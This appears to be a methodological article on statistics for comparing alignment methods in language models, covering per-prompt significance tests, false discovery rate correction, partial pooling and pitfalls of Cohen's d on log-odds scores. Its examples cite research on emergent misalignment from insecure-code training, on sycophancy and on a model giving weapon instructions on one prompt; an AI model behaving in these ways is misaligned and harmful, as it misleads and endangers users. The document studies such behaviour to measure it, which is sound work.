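With seven responses per method, the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/3432 = 0.0006, which is low enough for a single prompt to pass on its own. Resampling tests also have a minimum p-value. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) explains that with 1,000 bootstrap resamples, its minimum is 2/1001, or about 0.002. That would be too large for a lone discovery among 40 prompts. Adding resamples lowers this minimum and takes little computation, but lowering the minimum for Fisher's test requires more responses.

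### A published comparison, item by item

Published alignment comparisons that follow this whole procedure are hard to find. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) comes fairly close. It compares six language models and a group of humans on each task separately, using Fisher's exact test for categorical answers, and lists how many other models each model differs from. But it uses the Holm correction, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni that limits the family-wise error rate, not the false discovery rate. It also compares existing models rather than alignment methods.

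The closest match predates today's chat models. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a larger version of BERT, an early language model, was worse than a smaller one on any individual test items. Comparing one large model with one small model doesn't work, because predictions on individual items also change with the fine-tuning seed. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two copies of the same medium-sized model fine-tuned with different seeds gave different predictions on about 8% of items, though their overall accuracies differed by only 0.1%.

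They therefore pretrained ten models of each size with different seeds, fine-tuned each five times, and averaged over the five. This gave ten independent results per size on every item. They then ran Fisher's exact test on each item and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to estimate a minimum share of items on which the larger model was worse. They also picked the q that made this approach look best.

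Their alternative counts the items on which the larger model did worse by at least some margin, without testing each item individually. Then it shuffles the models into two mixed groups, each half large and half small, and counts again. Size can't explain a gap between mixed groups, so the second count estimates how many items chance alone would produce. The first count minus the second, divided by the number of items, is a lower bound on the true share of items on which the larger model is worse.

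| Comparison and approach | 2 pretrained models per size | 6 per size | 10 per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest BERT, Fisher with Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Smallest and largest BERT, shuffled baseline | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Base and large BERT, Fisher with Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Base and large BERT, shuffled baseline | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Zhong and colleagues attribute the zeros to minimum p-values. With two results per size, the smallest possible one-sided p-value on an item is 1/6. Even at a false discovery rate threshold of 25%, two-thirds of all items would have to show complete separation before any could count as a discovery. The shuffled baseline avoids this problem because it uses the whole distribution of differences, but it mainly estimates how many items got worse. It can identify particular items only when the margin is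 very large.

### Why the count is not an effect size

In the first row of that table, the estimate rises from 0% to 1.9% even though only the number of training runs changes and the two kinds of model stay the same. Counts of significant prompts also rise when a team collects more responses from the same models.

Suppose one method refuses exactly 60% of the time on each of 40 prompts and the other exactly 40%. With five responses per method on each prompt, one method refuses three times and the other twice, and every p-value is 1. With 50 responses, every p-value is about 0.07, so still no prompt is significant. With 100, every p-value is about 0.007 and all 40 prompts are significant, although the difference between the methods is still 20 percentage points.

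The number of significant mismatches can also move in a different direction from other measures of fit. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a language model predicted how people would answer 22 survey questions, before and after fine-tuning. When each question was tested separately, the simulated answers differed significantly from the real ones on 20 questions for the original model, and on 21 and 22 for two fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning made the simulation slightly worse by that count, but it brought the spread of answers much closer to the human data, where the average variance was 0.10. The fine-tuned models averaged 0.09 and the original model 0.06. The fine-tuned models ranked the questions' average answers about as well as the original, or slightly worse. A change of one or two questions out of 22 is too small to settle which model is best, and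 the count doesn't measure how large the mismatches are.

A related mistake is to compare two counts. A team might find that DPO differs from the base model on 12 prompts and SFT on only five, and conclude that DPO has the stronger effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), warns against this reasoning. Two effects can differ even if neither is significant, and they may not differ even if both are significant in the same direction. The study therefore tests the difference between models directly, on items both answered.

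### Selected prompts look more different than they are

The estimated differences for the significant prompts are too large on average, as is usual for significant results from low-powered tests. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a Type M error, where M stands for magnitude.

With five responses per method, a prompt can in practice pass the correction only if one method refuses every time and the other never does, so every significant prompt has an observed difference of 100 percentage points. If the true refusal rates are 70% and 30%, this happens in the right direction about 3% of the time, and the estimate is then 2.5 times the true difference. More responses reduce the overestimate but don't eliminate it. With 20 per method and refusal rates around the middle of the range, a prompt that is the only discovery needs a split such as 15 refusals against 4, a difference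 of 55 points. If the true difference is 30 points, that estimate is nearly double the true value.

Choosing prompts because they look interesting has a similar effect on the overall result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers who first demonstrated this featured eight questions that they had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. Models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight questions, compared with 6% on the 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

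Luck doesn't explain all of that gap. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, insecure training lowered the alignment score by 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 points on the 48. Because these were new responses, the training probably does affect answers to the eight questions more strongly, but those questions still overstate its effect on the average question.

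### Missing a shift that affects every prompt

Per-prompt tests are worst at finding what an alignment method is often supposed to produce, a moderate change across the whole benchmark.

Suppose the true refusal rates are 60% and 40% on every one of the 40 prompts, and the team again has five responses per method. Each prompt has about a 0.6% chance of complete separation, so the expected number of completely separated prompts is 0.25, and reaching the required seven is practically impossible. The team would report that the methods differ on 0 of 40 prompts.

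A paired analysis of the same responses averages the difference over prompts. The chance error in one prompt's difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.24/5 + 0.24/5} \approx 0.31$. Averaging over 40 prompts reduces this to about 0.05, so the true difference of 0.20 is about four standard errors from zero. The analysis would detect a difference of that size about 98% of the time, and a difference of 0.10 about half the time.

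Studies of alignment methods often use a single test across prompts. *Bioalignment* (2026), which fine-tuned models to favour biological solutions over synthetic ones, compared each model with its base version using one paired t-test over 50 prompts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sampled 20 responses per question, recorded how often the model chose a misaligned option, and ran one test on the whole set, with the fine-tuned and base models paired by question. Most easy questions had a score of zero, so individual tests on them would have found little.

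It then required that a statistically significant change also exceed a minimum effect size, which it calibrated with six harmless fine-tuning runs on each model. This addresses the opposite risk, that a test with plenty of data detects a shift too small to matter.

Benjamini and Hochberg suggested using a set of discoveries to reach an overall decision. In their example, researchers test a new medical treatment on many outcomes and recommend it if enough of them improve, since a few false positives won't change the recommendation. A doctor can't sensibly average separate outcomes such as deaths and bleeding. Fifty harmful requests, however, are usually repeated measurements of one tendency, so the team can average the results, and the average is closer to what it wants to know. Per-prompt discoveries make more sense if each prompt tests a distinct requirement.

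### Correcting across models instead of prompts

False discovery rate correction works better when each test combines many prompts. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) compared steered and unsteered outputs on about 500 prompts at a time, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across 408 of these comparisons. With that many prompts, a test can produce a p-value small enough to remain significant after the correction.

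Schreiber and Goldstein also corrected at this higher level. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two random seeds. One model lacked a result for the second seed, which left 23 combinations of model and seed. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10.

Each test covered one model with one seed and compared the mean scores after secure and insecure training. As a check, a second set of tests compared the share of completions scoring below 3. Both measures showed seven cases of emergent misalignment before correction. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, six remained by mean score and five by proportion.

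Those corrected counts don't follow from the p-values in the paper. Six of the mean-score p-values are below 0.001 and the seventh is 0.010. The procedure compares the seventh with 7/23 × 0.05 = 0.0152, so it should keep all seven. Six is what Bonferroni would give. In the one case where the paper says the two measures disagree, it reports an adjusted p-value of 0.023 for the proportion test, which is still below 0.05. The main classification is the same either way, because the two models with significant effects on both seeds had p < 0.001 each time.

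An FDR correction works well for choosing which models to examine more closely, since a few false leads would do little harm. It is less suited to the finding that only 2 of 12 models showed consistent emergent misalignment, because that count depends on which differences reached significance, not just on how large they were. With the first seed, Qwen3-235B had a score difference of 1.02 and counted as misaligned, while Llama-3.1-70B had 0.99 and didn't, because its p-value was 0.051. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had a larger difference than either, 1.34, but its p-value was 0.205. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation between model size and average score difference is more informative here, because it uses the differences themselves.

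They also searched backwards for the last checkpoint at which secure and insecure training didn't differ significantly, and labelled it safe. With a smaller benchmark, they would find fewer significant differences and so label more checkpoints safe, even if the models were just as misaligned.

### Screening for individual dangerous failures

An average can hide a serious problem. If a new method improves a model's refusals on 49 prompts but makes it give working instructions for a weapon on the fiftieth, the team needs to know about that prompt. Per-prompt analysis is the right approach here, and the FDR is a reasonable error rate to control. Benjamini and Hochberg list screening among its main uses, such as testing many chemicals as possible drugs. Researchers want as many leads as possible, but too many false ones would waste follow-up work.

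*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to changes in model behaviour. A language model compares pairs of responses from two models and generates a candidate description of how they differ. The researchers then test each description on responses to other prompts and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% within each dataset. Testing on different prompts ensures that a description based on a quirk of the first set isn't confirmed by that same quirk.

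A team screening prompts usually cares only about those that got worse, so it can use one-sided tests to make the screen more sensitive. With five responses per method, this halves the smallest possible p-value to 0.004 and reduces the required number of completely separated prompts from seven to four. If someone will check every flagged prompt anyway, the team can also raise q above 5%. With one-sided tests and q at 25%, a completely separated prompt is flagged even if it is the only one.

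Controlling the FDR limits false alarms but not missed failures, which may do far more harm. A model that gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time will give none in five attempts 77% of the time. A team would need 59 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the most serious requests, it is simpler to collect many responses and have someone read every dangerous one, whether or not the other method does better. If a test flags a prompt, fresh responses to it will give an estimate without the exaggeration that comes from selection.

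### Partial pooling as an alternative

A team may also want a reasonable estimate for every prompt instead of a list of significant ones. Estimating each prompt separately gives noisy results, and using the overall average ignores real differences between prompts. Partial pooling moves each prompt's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the data for that prompt are noisier.

In the simplest version, if $d_i$ is the observed difference on prompt i and $\bar d$ is the average difference, the estimate is

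$$\hat\theta_i = w\,d_i + (1-w)\,\bar d, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between prompts and s is the standard error of one prompt's difference. If s is small, w is close to 1 and the estimate barely moves.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o on the eight original questions, for example, the gap between secure and insecure training averaged 12.9 points. It ranged from 2.1 points, on a question about a user who has had enough of her husband, to 32.1 points, on "What is your wish?" Their reported effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With roughly 100 responses per question from each model, s is about 2.1 and τ is about 11.7. So w is about 0.97, and the estimate for "What is your wish?" falls only from 32.1 to 31.5.

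If a team had only five responses per question from each model and observed the same 32.1 points, the standard error would be 9.5 and w about 0.60, so the estimate would fall to 24.5. This assumes equal noise on every question, which is only roughly true, but it shows how the method corrects for the luck that puts a prompt at the top of a list.

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argue that multilevel models, which do this pooling automatically, usually make a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary. A correction such as Bonferroni raises the standard of evidence but leaves the estimates unchanged, while partial pooling makes extreme estimates from noisy data less extreme, which leads to fewer false claims. A consistent shift also stays visible because the model includes the average difference.

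Partial pooling can understate a large change on a single prompt, which is the case where per-prompt screening is most useful. The usual model assumes that the true differences follow a bell curve around the average. If responses to 49 prompts barely change and responses to one become dangerous, the model will treat much of that one change as noise and pull its estimate towards the other 49. Collecting more responses to that prompt reduces the pull. The analyst can also use a distribution that allows occasional extreme values, or pool only within categories of similar prompts. With a few dozen prompts, however, the data give only a rough estimate of τ, and therefore of how strongly to pool.

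## Cohen's d computed on log-odds scores

Many researchers use Cohen's d to report how large the difference between two methods is. Dividing by a standard deviation is meant to make results comparable across scales, but it often fails to do so on log-odds scores. Two teams can observe the same change in behaviour and report values of d that are several times apart, and d can be sizeable even when the model's preferred answer doesn't change on any prompt.

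### Where the scores come from

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number z, called a logit. The probability of token A is $e^{z_A}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. That sum is identical for tokens A and B, so it cancels in their ratio:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B.$$

If p is A's share of the two tokens' combined probability, this difference equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of zero means the two tokens are equally likely, and a positive score means A is more likely.

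In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built a steering vector for each of 36 behaviours and added it to the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts were questions with two options, A and B, such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The score was the logit of the letter that matched the target behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. Braun measured how far each vector moved this score on 500 new prompts per behaviour.

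Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used a similar score for moral judgements. The prompts are questions about whether an action is acceptable, and they appeal either to a rule or to the consequences. The score is the logarithm of the summed probabilities of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, minus the logarithm of the same sum for the opposite words.

A team that can't see the logits can convert pass rates instead. Eight refusals in ten responses give ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

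Braun reports the change in raw logits and the share of prompts on which steering pushed the score the wrong way. Shi reports the average change and Cohen's d values of up to 1.66.

### The choice of standard deviation

Suppose methods A and B answered the same prompts, with mean scores $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ across prompts. The usual version of d divides by the pooled standard deviation:

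$$d = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/2}}.$$

Another version, $d_z$, uses the difference between the methods on each prompt. It divides the average difference by $s_D$, the standard deviation of those differences. The numerator is the same as before, but the denominator now depends on r, the correlation between the two methods' scores:

$$s_D^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B.$$

If both methods have the same standard deviation s, then $s_D = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, and so

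$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

The two versions are equal only when r = 0.5. With an average shift of 0.5 logits, a standard deviation of 2 across prompts and a correlation of 0.95, the pooled version is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The standard deviation of the differences is 2 × √0.1 = 0.63, so $d_z$ is 0.79. By Cohen's labels (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large), the shift is close to small in the pooled version and close to large in $d_z$. A correlation of 0.99 would raise $d_z$ to 1.77. Correlations this high are plausible when both models come from the same base model and the prompts vary a lot.

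Shi's values are $d_z$, the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, although the paper calls them Cohen's d. On 60 rule-based prompts, the mean shift was 2.025 logits and the standard deviation of the shifts was 1.967, so $d_z$ was 1.03. If the scores themselves had a standard deviation of 4 logits across prompts, both before and after steering, Cohen's d computed with the pooled standard deviation would be only 0.51. The mean shift is also uncertain, because a separate table in the paper gives −1.08 logits for what appears to be the same condition.

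A large $d_z$ means the shifts were consistent, but they may still be small. In Shi's results, steering in the opposite direction moved a different set of prompts by −1.38 logits, with a $d_z$ of −1.14. This shift is smaller than the 2.03-logit shift, but its effect size is larger because it varied less from prompt to prompt. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a $d_z$ of 1.03 implies about 15% of prompts moved the wrong way. Braun counts those prompts directly, which gives the same kind of information without assuming a bell curve.

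Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends $d_z$ for planning paired studies, where power depends on how consistent the differences are. For comparisons between studies he generally recommends $d_{av}$, which divides by the average of the two methods' standard deviations and ignores the correlation between their scores. He also considers Cohen's labels arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same literature. Such comparisons require studies that used the same version of $d$, and *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (2019), a tutorial on statistical power, suggests that many published meta-analyses mix $d_z$ and $d_{av}$.

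Confusing the two kinds of d can leave a study with too few prompts. If each method gets its own set of prompts, detecting a d of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 250 prompts per method. A team that mistook the 0.79 from the example for an ordinary d would plan for about 26.

### How averaging responses raises the effect size

The standard deviation in the denominator includes measurement noise, which shrinks when more responses are averaged per prompt. Suppose one model refuses every prompt 60% of the time and the other 50%, a true difference of 0.41 logits. With 20 responses per prompt from each model, the measured differences have a standard deviation of about 0.64 from chance alone, so $d_z$ is about 0.63. With 80 responses, the standard deviation halves and $d_z$ rises to about 1.27, although neither model has changed.

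In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) found the same pattern in a large set of human reaction times. In the full data, 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words, and a related hint made them about 16 milliseconds faster. The effect size d was 0.19 when they averaged each person's times over 20 words and 0.87 when they averaged over 420. They conclude that a meta-analysis must account for the number of observations behind each average.

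In practice, the true shift also varies between prompts, so $d_z$ levels off once sampling noise is small compared with that variation. The pooled d usually rises less as sampling noise falls, because much of its denominator comes from lasting differences between prompts. A study that computes its scores directly from the logits has no sampling noise, so it can report a larger effect than a study of the same models that samples ten responses per prompt.

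### When models differ in spread

Dividing by a standard deviation can even reverse the order of two models. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* provides an example, although its scores are ratings from 1 to 7 and not log-odds. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models how far they agreed with moral statements, and compared the answers with those of a human sample. On the statements that endorse harming innocent people for a greater good, the human average was 3.31, compared with 2.04 for GPT-4 and 2.12 for Claude 3 Haiku.

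GPT-4 was 1.27 points from the human average and Claude 3 Haiku was 1.19 points from it, but GPT-4's reported d was smaller in absolute value (−0.73 against −0.88). The reported values match each gap divided by that model's own standard deviation, which was 1.75 for GPT-4 and 1.35 for Claude 3 Haiku. Dividing both gaps by the human standard deviation of 1.22 gives −1.04 for GPT-4 and −0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku, so the model with the larger gap also has the larger d in absolute value.

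Each model's standard deviation came from 240 ratings, ten for each combination of four statements and six wordings of the instructions. A model whose answers depend more on the wording therefore gets a smaller d for the same difference in means.

Lakens recommends a version of Cohen's d called Glass's Δ when an intervention may change the spread of scores. It divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of one condition, usually the one before the intervention. This gives every method trained from the same base model the same denominator. It doesn't help if training has changed the scale of the scores.

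### When training changes confidence

Suppose training doubles the log-odds on every prompt, so a score of 3 becomes 6 and a score of −1 becomes −2. No score changes sign, so the preferred answer stays the same on every prompt. If the original scores had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the new ones have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 4. The pooled standard deviation is √((4 + 16)/2) = 3.16, so d is −1/3.16, or about −0.32.

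| Version | Divides the average difference by | Average shift of 0.5 logits, r = 0.95 | Every log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Pooled standard deviation | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| $d_{av}$ | Average of the two standard deviations | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Glass's Δ | Original model's standard deviation | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| $d_z$ | Standard deviation of the differences | 0.79 | −0.50 |

With 50 prompts, a paired t-test on the doubled scores would give p < 0.001. The sign of d depends on the original mean. If that mean were +1, the same training would produce a d of +0.32, so it could look harmful on one set of prompts and helpful on another.

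Halving the sampling temperature exactly doubles every log-odds score, because the model divides its logits by the temperature before it calculates probabilities. A user who always gets the most likely answer sees no difference, but sampled answers do change. When a prompt's score moves from −1 to −2, the chance of the positive answer falls from 27% to 12%. The doubling makes the model more certain of the preferences it already had, but doesn't move them all in one direction.

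Alignment methods change a model's confidence. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that DPO and related methods can substantially alter a model's output probabilities. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained with SFT had well-calibrated confidence, meaning its stated probabilities roughly matched how often it was right. DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse. Someone comparing SFT and DPO on log-odds scores could therefore mistake a difference in confidence for a difference in values.

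Exact doubling is a simplification. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that adjusting a single temperature works well for repairing an aligned model's confidence but is not enough, so the real changes are more complicated than multiplying every score by one number.

The answer format also affects the scale. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, steered models towards judging a proposed answer correct. Each unit of steering raised the log-odds by 2.39 when the models answered Yes or No, by 1.30 when A meant correct and B incorrect, and by only 0.46 when the letters had the opposite meanings. Shifts in log-odds are therefore comparable between studies only if the models answered in the same format.

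### What one logit does to a probability

Adding one logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts.

| Starting probability | After adding 1 logit | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 6 |

An average shift of one logit can thus accompany a large change in the model's behavior or almost none. Shi's steering moved the log-odds by an average of up to 2.9 logits in a set of 60 prompts, but raised overall accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%, a net gain of about nine correct answers out of 240. On ten further prompts with a consequence-based framing, the average shift was 2.61 logits and no answers changed. Shi attributes this to the model already being very confident in its answers. A shift of that size would raise a probability of 1% to about 12%, which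 is too little to change the preferred answer.

Researchers don't agree on a minimum shift that matters. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts a steered response as effective if its logit difference moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but acknowledges that the shift needed for a meaningful change is not well established. Adding 0.2 logits takes a probability from 50% to 55%, or from 1% to 1.2%.

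### Prompts with pass rates of 0% or 100%

Log-odds calculated from pass rates have a further problem, because ln(p/(1−p)) is infinite when the pass rate p is 0 or 1. This is common on small benchmarks, where a rare behaviour often doesn't appear in any of ten responses.

Log-odds are infinite when either count is zero, so analysts usually add a small constant to both the compliant and noncompliant counts. For 0 compliant responses out of 10, adding 0.5 gives ln(0.5/10.5) = −3.04, while adding 0.05 gives ln(0.05/10.05) = −5.30. The data don't determine which constant is right.

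The constant also affects how much a single response changes the score. Going from 0 to 1 compliant responses out of 10 raises the score by 1.20 logits with the larger constant and by 3.15 with the smaller one. Going from 5 to 6 raises it by about 0.4 with either. The score also depends on the number of responses. With a constant of 0.5, a model that never complies scores −3.04 after 10 responses and −5.30 after 100.

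These choices also affect d. Suppose two models each answer 50 prompts ten times. On 40 of the prompts, model A never complies and model B complies once per prompt. On the other ten, both models comply five times per prompt. Overall, A complies 10% of the time and B 18%. Adding 0.5 to the counts gives a pooled d of 0.94, and adding 0.05 gives 1.54.

Dropping the prompts with zero counts removes the prompts on which a safe model does best, so it doesn't solve the problem. Cochrane, which publishes guidance on medical reviews, points out that studies with no events provide no information about the odds ratio. Likewise, a prompt on which neither model ever complies provides no information about the ratio of their odds. It is still evidence that both compliance rates are low, and computing the difference in rates uses that evidence.

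### Converting an odds ratio into d

A team with pass-or-fail data can get an effect size without giving each prompt its own log-odds. The odds ratio is one method's odds of a given response divided by the other's. For the 10% and 18% compliance rates it is (0.18/0.82)/(0.10/0.90) = 1.98, and its logarithm is 0.68. Chinn (2000) showed that dividing the log odds ratio by 1.81 turns it into an effect size comparable to d:

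$$d \approx \ln(\text{odds ratio}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}.$$

Here it gives 0.38, far below the 0.94 and 1.54 from the same responses.

The conversion assumes that each pass-or-fail response reflects a continuous tendency, and that the response counts as compliant if the tendency exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the tendency follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails, and has the same spread under both methods. The number comes from the standard deviation of a standard logistic distribution, which is π/√3, or 1.81.

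The conversion from a log odds ratio to d always divides by 1.81, while a d calculated from prompt-level log-odds divides by the standard deviation across the team's prompts, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable. A shift of 0.5 logits gives a d of 0.25 on varied prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and a d of 1.0 on similar prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The conversion gives 0.28 in both cases. Chinn warns that effect sizes are valid only if the variation is comparable across studies, and benchmarks that different teams wrote for different purposes rarely meet that condition.

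### Small samples and wide intervals

On small samples, d is slightly too large on average. Hedges' correction reduces it. For two separate groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the corrected value is

$$g = d\left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2) - 9}\right).$$

With ten scores per group, the correction lowers d by about 4%. Lakens gives an example in which 1.13 becomes 1.08. With 50 per group, the reduction is less than 1%. The correction is worth making because it is easy to apply, but it doesn't fix the choice of denominator or the exaggeration that comes from reporting only significant results.

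Uncertainty is a much larger problem. In Lakens's example, the 95% interval around 1.13 runs from 0.16 to 2.06. For larger groups of equal size n, the standard error of d is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4n}}.$$

With 50 separate prompts per method and a d of 0.5, the standard error of d is 0.20 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90. That range extends from below Cohen's value for a "small" effect (0.2) to above his value for a "large" one (0.8).

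For $d_z$ the standard error is about $\sqrt{1/n + d_z^2/(2n)}$. Shi's value of 1.03 from 60 prompts therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 1.34. These formulas assume independent scores that are close to normal, so they are only rough when many prompts have scores of 0% or 100%. They also leave out variation between training runs.

### The case for log-odds

Shi uses log-odds because probabilities hide changes near 0 and 1. In Shi's data, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 for 59% of the examples. At a probability of 0.01, a shift of one logit changes the probability by less than 0.02, so an average of probability changes would mostly reflect the minority of prompts on which the model was undecided.

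The argument for log-odds is even stronger for rare dangerous behaviour. If training raises the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the probability rises by only 0.09 percentage points, but the log-odds rise by 2.3. Over a million such requests, harmful answers would increase from about 100 to about 1,000. Log-odds can also show that a model is moving towards a different answer before it gives that answer. Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations also suggested that converting some scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds makes standard statistical tests work better.

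These are reasons to use the log-odds scale, but not to divide by a standard deviation. A rise of 2.3 in the log-odds already means that the odds increased tenfold. Dividing by the standard deviation across prompts loses that interpretation and makes the result depend on which other prompts the team included.

### What to report instead

Teams should first report the average change in log-odds, in logits, with a confidence interval computed from the paired differences if both methods answered the same prompts. They can also report the average change in probability and the number of prompts on which the preferred answer changed. For the example in which every log-odds doubled, they would write "−1.0 logits on average, and 0 of 50 preferred answers changed", which is much harder to misread than "d = −0.32".

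Plotting each prompt's new score against its old one helps distinguish a shift from a change in confidence. If every score rose by 0.5 logits, the points lie on a line with slope 1, 0.5 logits above the diagonal. If every score doubled, they lie on a line through the origin with slope 2. Noise in the old scores flattens the slope, so the plot works best with scores read directly from the logits.

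Steering studies can also vary the strength of the intervention. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarises steering as the slope of the average logit difference against steering strength, which separates the model's responsiveness from its original preference. Braun uses the same measure and also counts the prompts that moved the wrong way. A random direction is a useful comparison because a d measured against zero does not show how much a meaningless intervention can move the score. At a lower steering strength, Shi's direction changed the log-odds by an average of 1.7 logits, ignoring sign, while two random directions changed them by 0.8 and 0.6.

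For sampled pass-or-fail responses, the difference in pass rates can be computed without adding a constant. A logistic mixed model can estimate a difference in log-odds directly from the counts, without first converting each prompt's pass rate. A team that does convert pass rates to log-odds should report the constant it added and repeat the analysis with a different one.

Some readers will still want d, for example to include the study in a meta-analysis. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* (2026), a study of associations between words and colours, reports both $d_z$ and $d_{av}$ where it can and explains what each divides by. An alignment study can do the same and also report both methods' standard deviations, the correlation between their scores and the number of responses per prompt.

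## Comparing methods on the same prompts: fine-tuning and DPO with 50 prompts

A paired design usually makes a comparison more precise because some prompts are harder than others for both models. Subtracting one method's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared difficulty. Pairing helps more when the two models tend to score high and low on the same prompts.

### A study with three models and three assessors

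Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, tested whether expert-curated data could align a four-billion-parameter model with a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts in three teams prepared the data. The researchers then trained three models:

- **Baseline** went through an existing SFT stage and then an existing DPO stage.
- **SFT-Only** had about 2,800 curated example answers added to the SFT stage. Its DPO stage was the same as Baseline's.
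- **SFT+DPO** had the same examples, and also about 5,400 curated preference pairs added to the DPO stage.

The names are misleading because all three models went through both SFT and DPO. Comparing SFT-Only with SFT+DPO therefore measures the effect of the extra preference data, which made up less than 3% of all the preference pairs, rather than the effect of adding DPO to SFT.

For the test, each of the three team leads wrote 50 new prompts. All three then judged each pair of models on all 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written which response. They could prefer either response, call a tie if both were good, or mark both as failures.

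Across all judgments, assessors preferred SFT-Only to Baseline 51.3% of the time and Baseline to SFT-Only 14.4%. SFT+DPO beat SFT-Only by a much smaller margin, 28.0% to 20.9%.

### What the chi-squared tests compare

The paper's appendix reports a chi-squared test for each assessor and each pair of models. Each test checks whether the four possible outcomes occurred at the same rates on the assessor's own 50 prompts as on the other teams' 100. The tests therefore compare two sets of prompts, although they are easy to mistake for tests of which model is better.

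The ratings from the lead of Team 3 show how different those questions are. For SFT-Only against SFT+DPO, the chi-squared test gives p < 0.001. But across all 150 prompts, the lead preferred SFT-Only 42 times and SFT+DPO 55 times, a split that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.22). The chi-squared result mostly reflects how often the lead marked both responses as failures, which was on 34% of the Team 3 prompts and 4% of the others.

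The lead of Team 1 preferred SFT-Only to Baseline on 64% of the Team 1 prompts but only 21% of the others. The prompts themselves, rather than bias towards familiar questions, probably explain much of this difference, because the other two assessors also favoured SFT-Only most often on Team 1's prompts (94% and 82%).

### Sign tests on one assessor's judgments

A sign test does compare the models. It keeps only the decisive prompts, on which the assessor preferred one response, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. With n decisive prompts, of which the less successful model won k, the exact two-sided p-value is

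$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\frac{1}{2^n},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies this test to the judgments of Team 1's lead.

| Comparison | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Both fail | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against SFT-Only | 50 own | 1 to 32 | 3 | 14 | < 0.001 |
| Baseline against SFT-Only | 100 others' | 10 to 21 | 35 | 34 | 0.071 |
| Baseline against SFT+DPO | 50 own | 1 to 32 | 6 | 11 | < 0.001 |
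| Baseline against SFT+DPO | 100 others' | 9 to 21 | 34 | 36 | 0.043 |
| SFT-Only against SFT+DPO | 50 own | 5 to 6 | 30 | 9 | 1.00 |
| SFT-Only against SFT+DPO | 100 others' | 11 to 9 | 45 | 35 | 0.82 |

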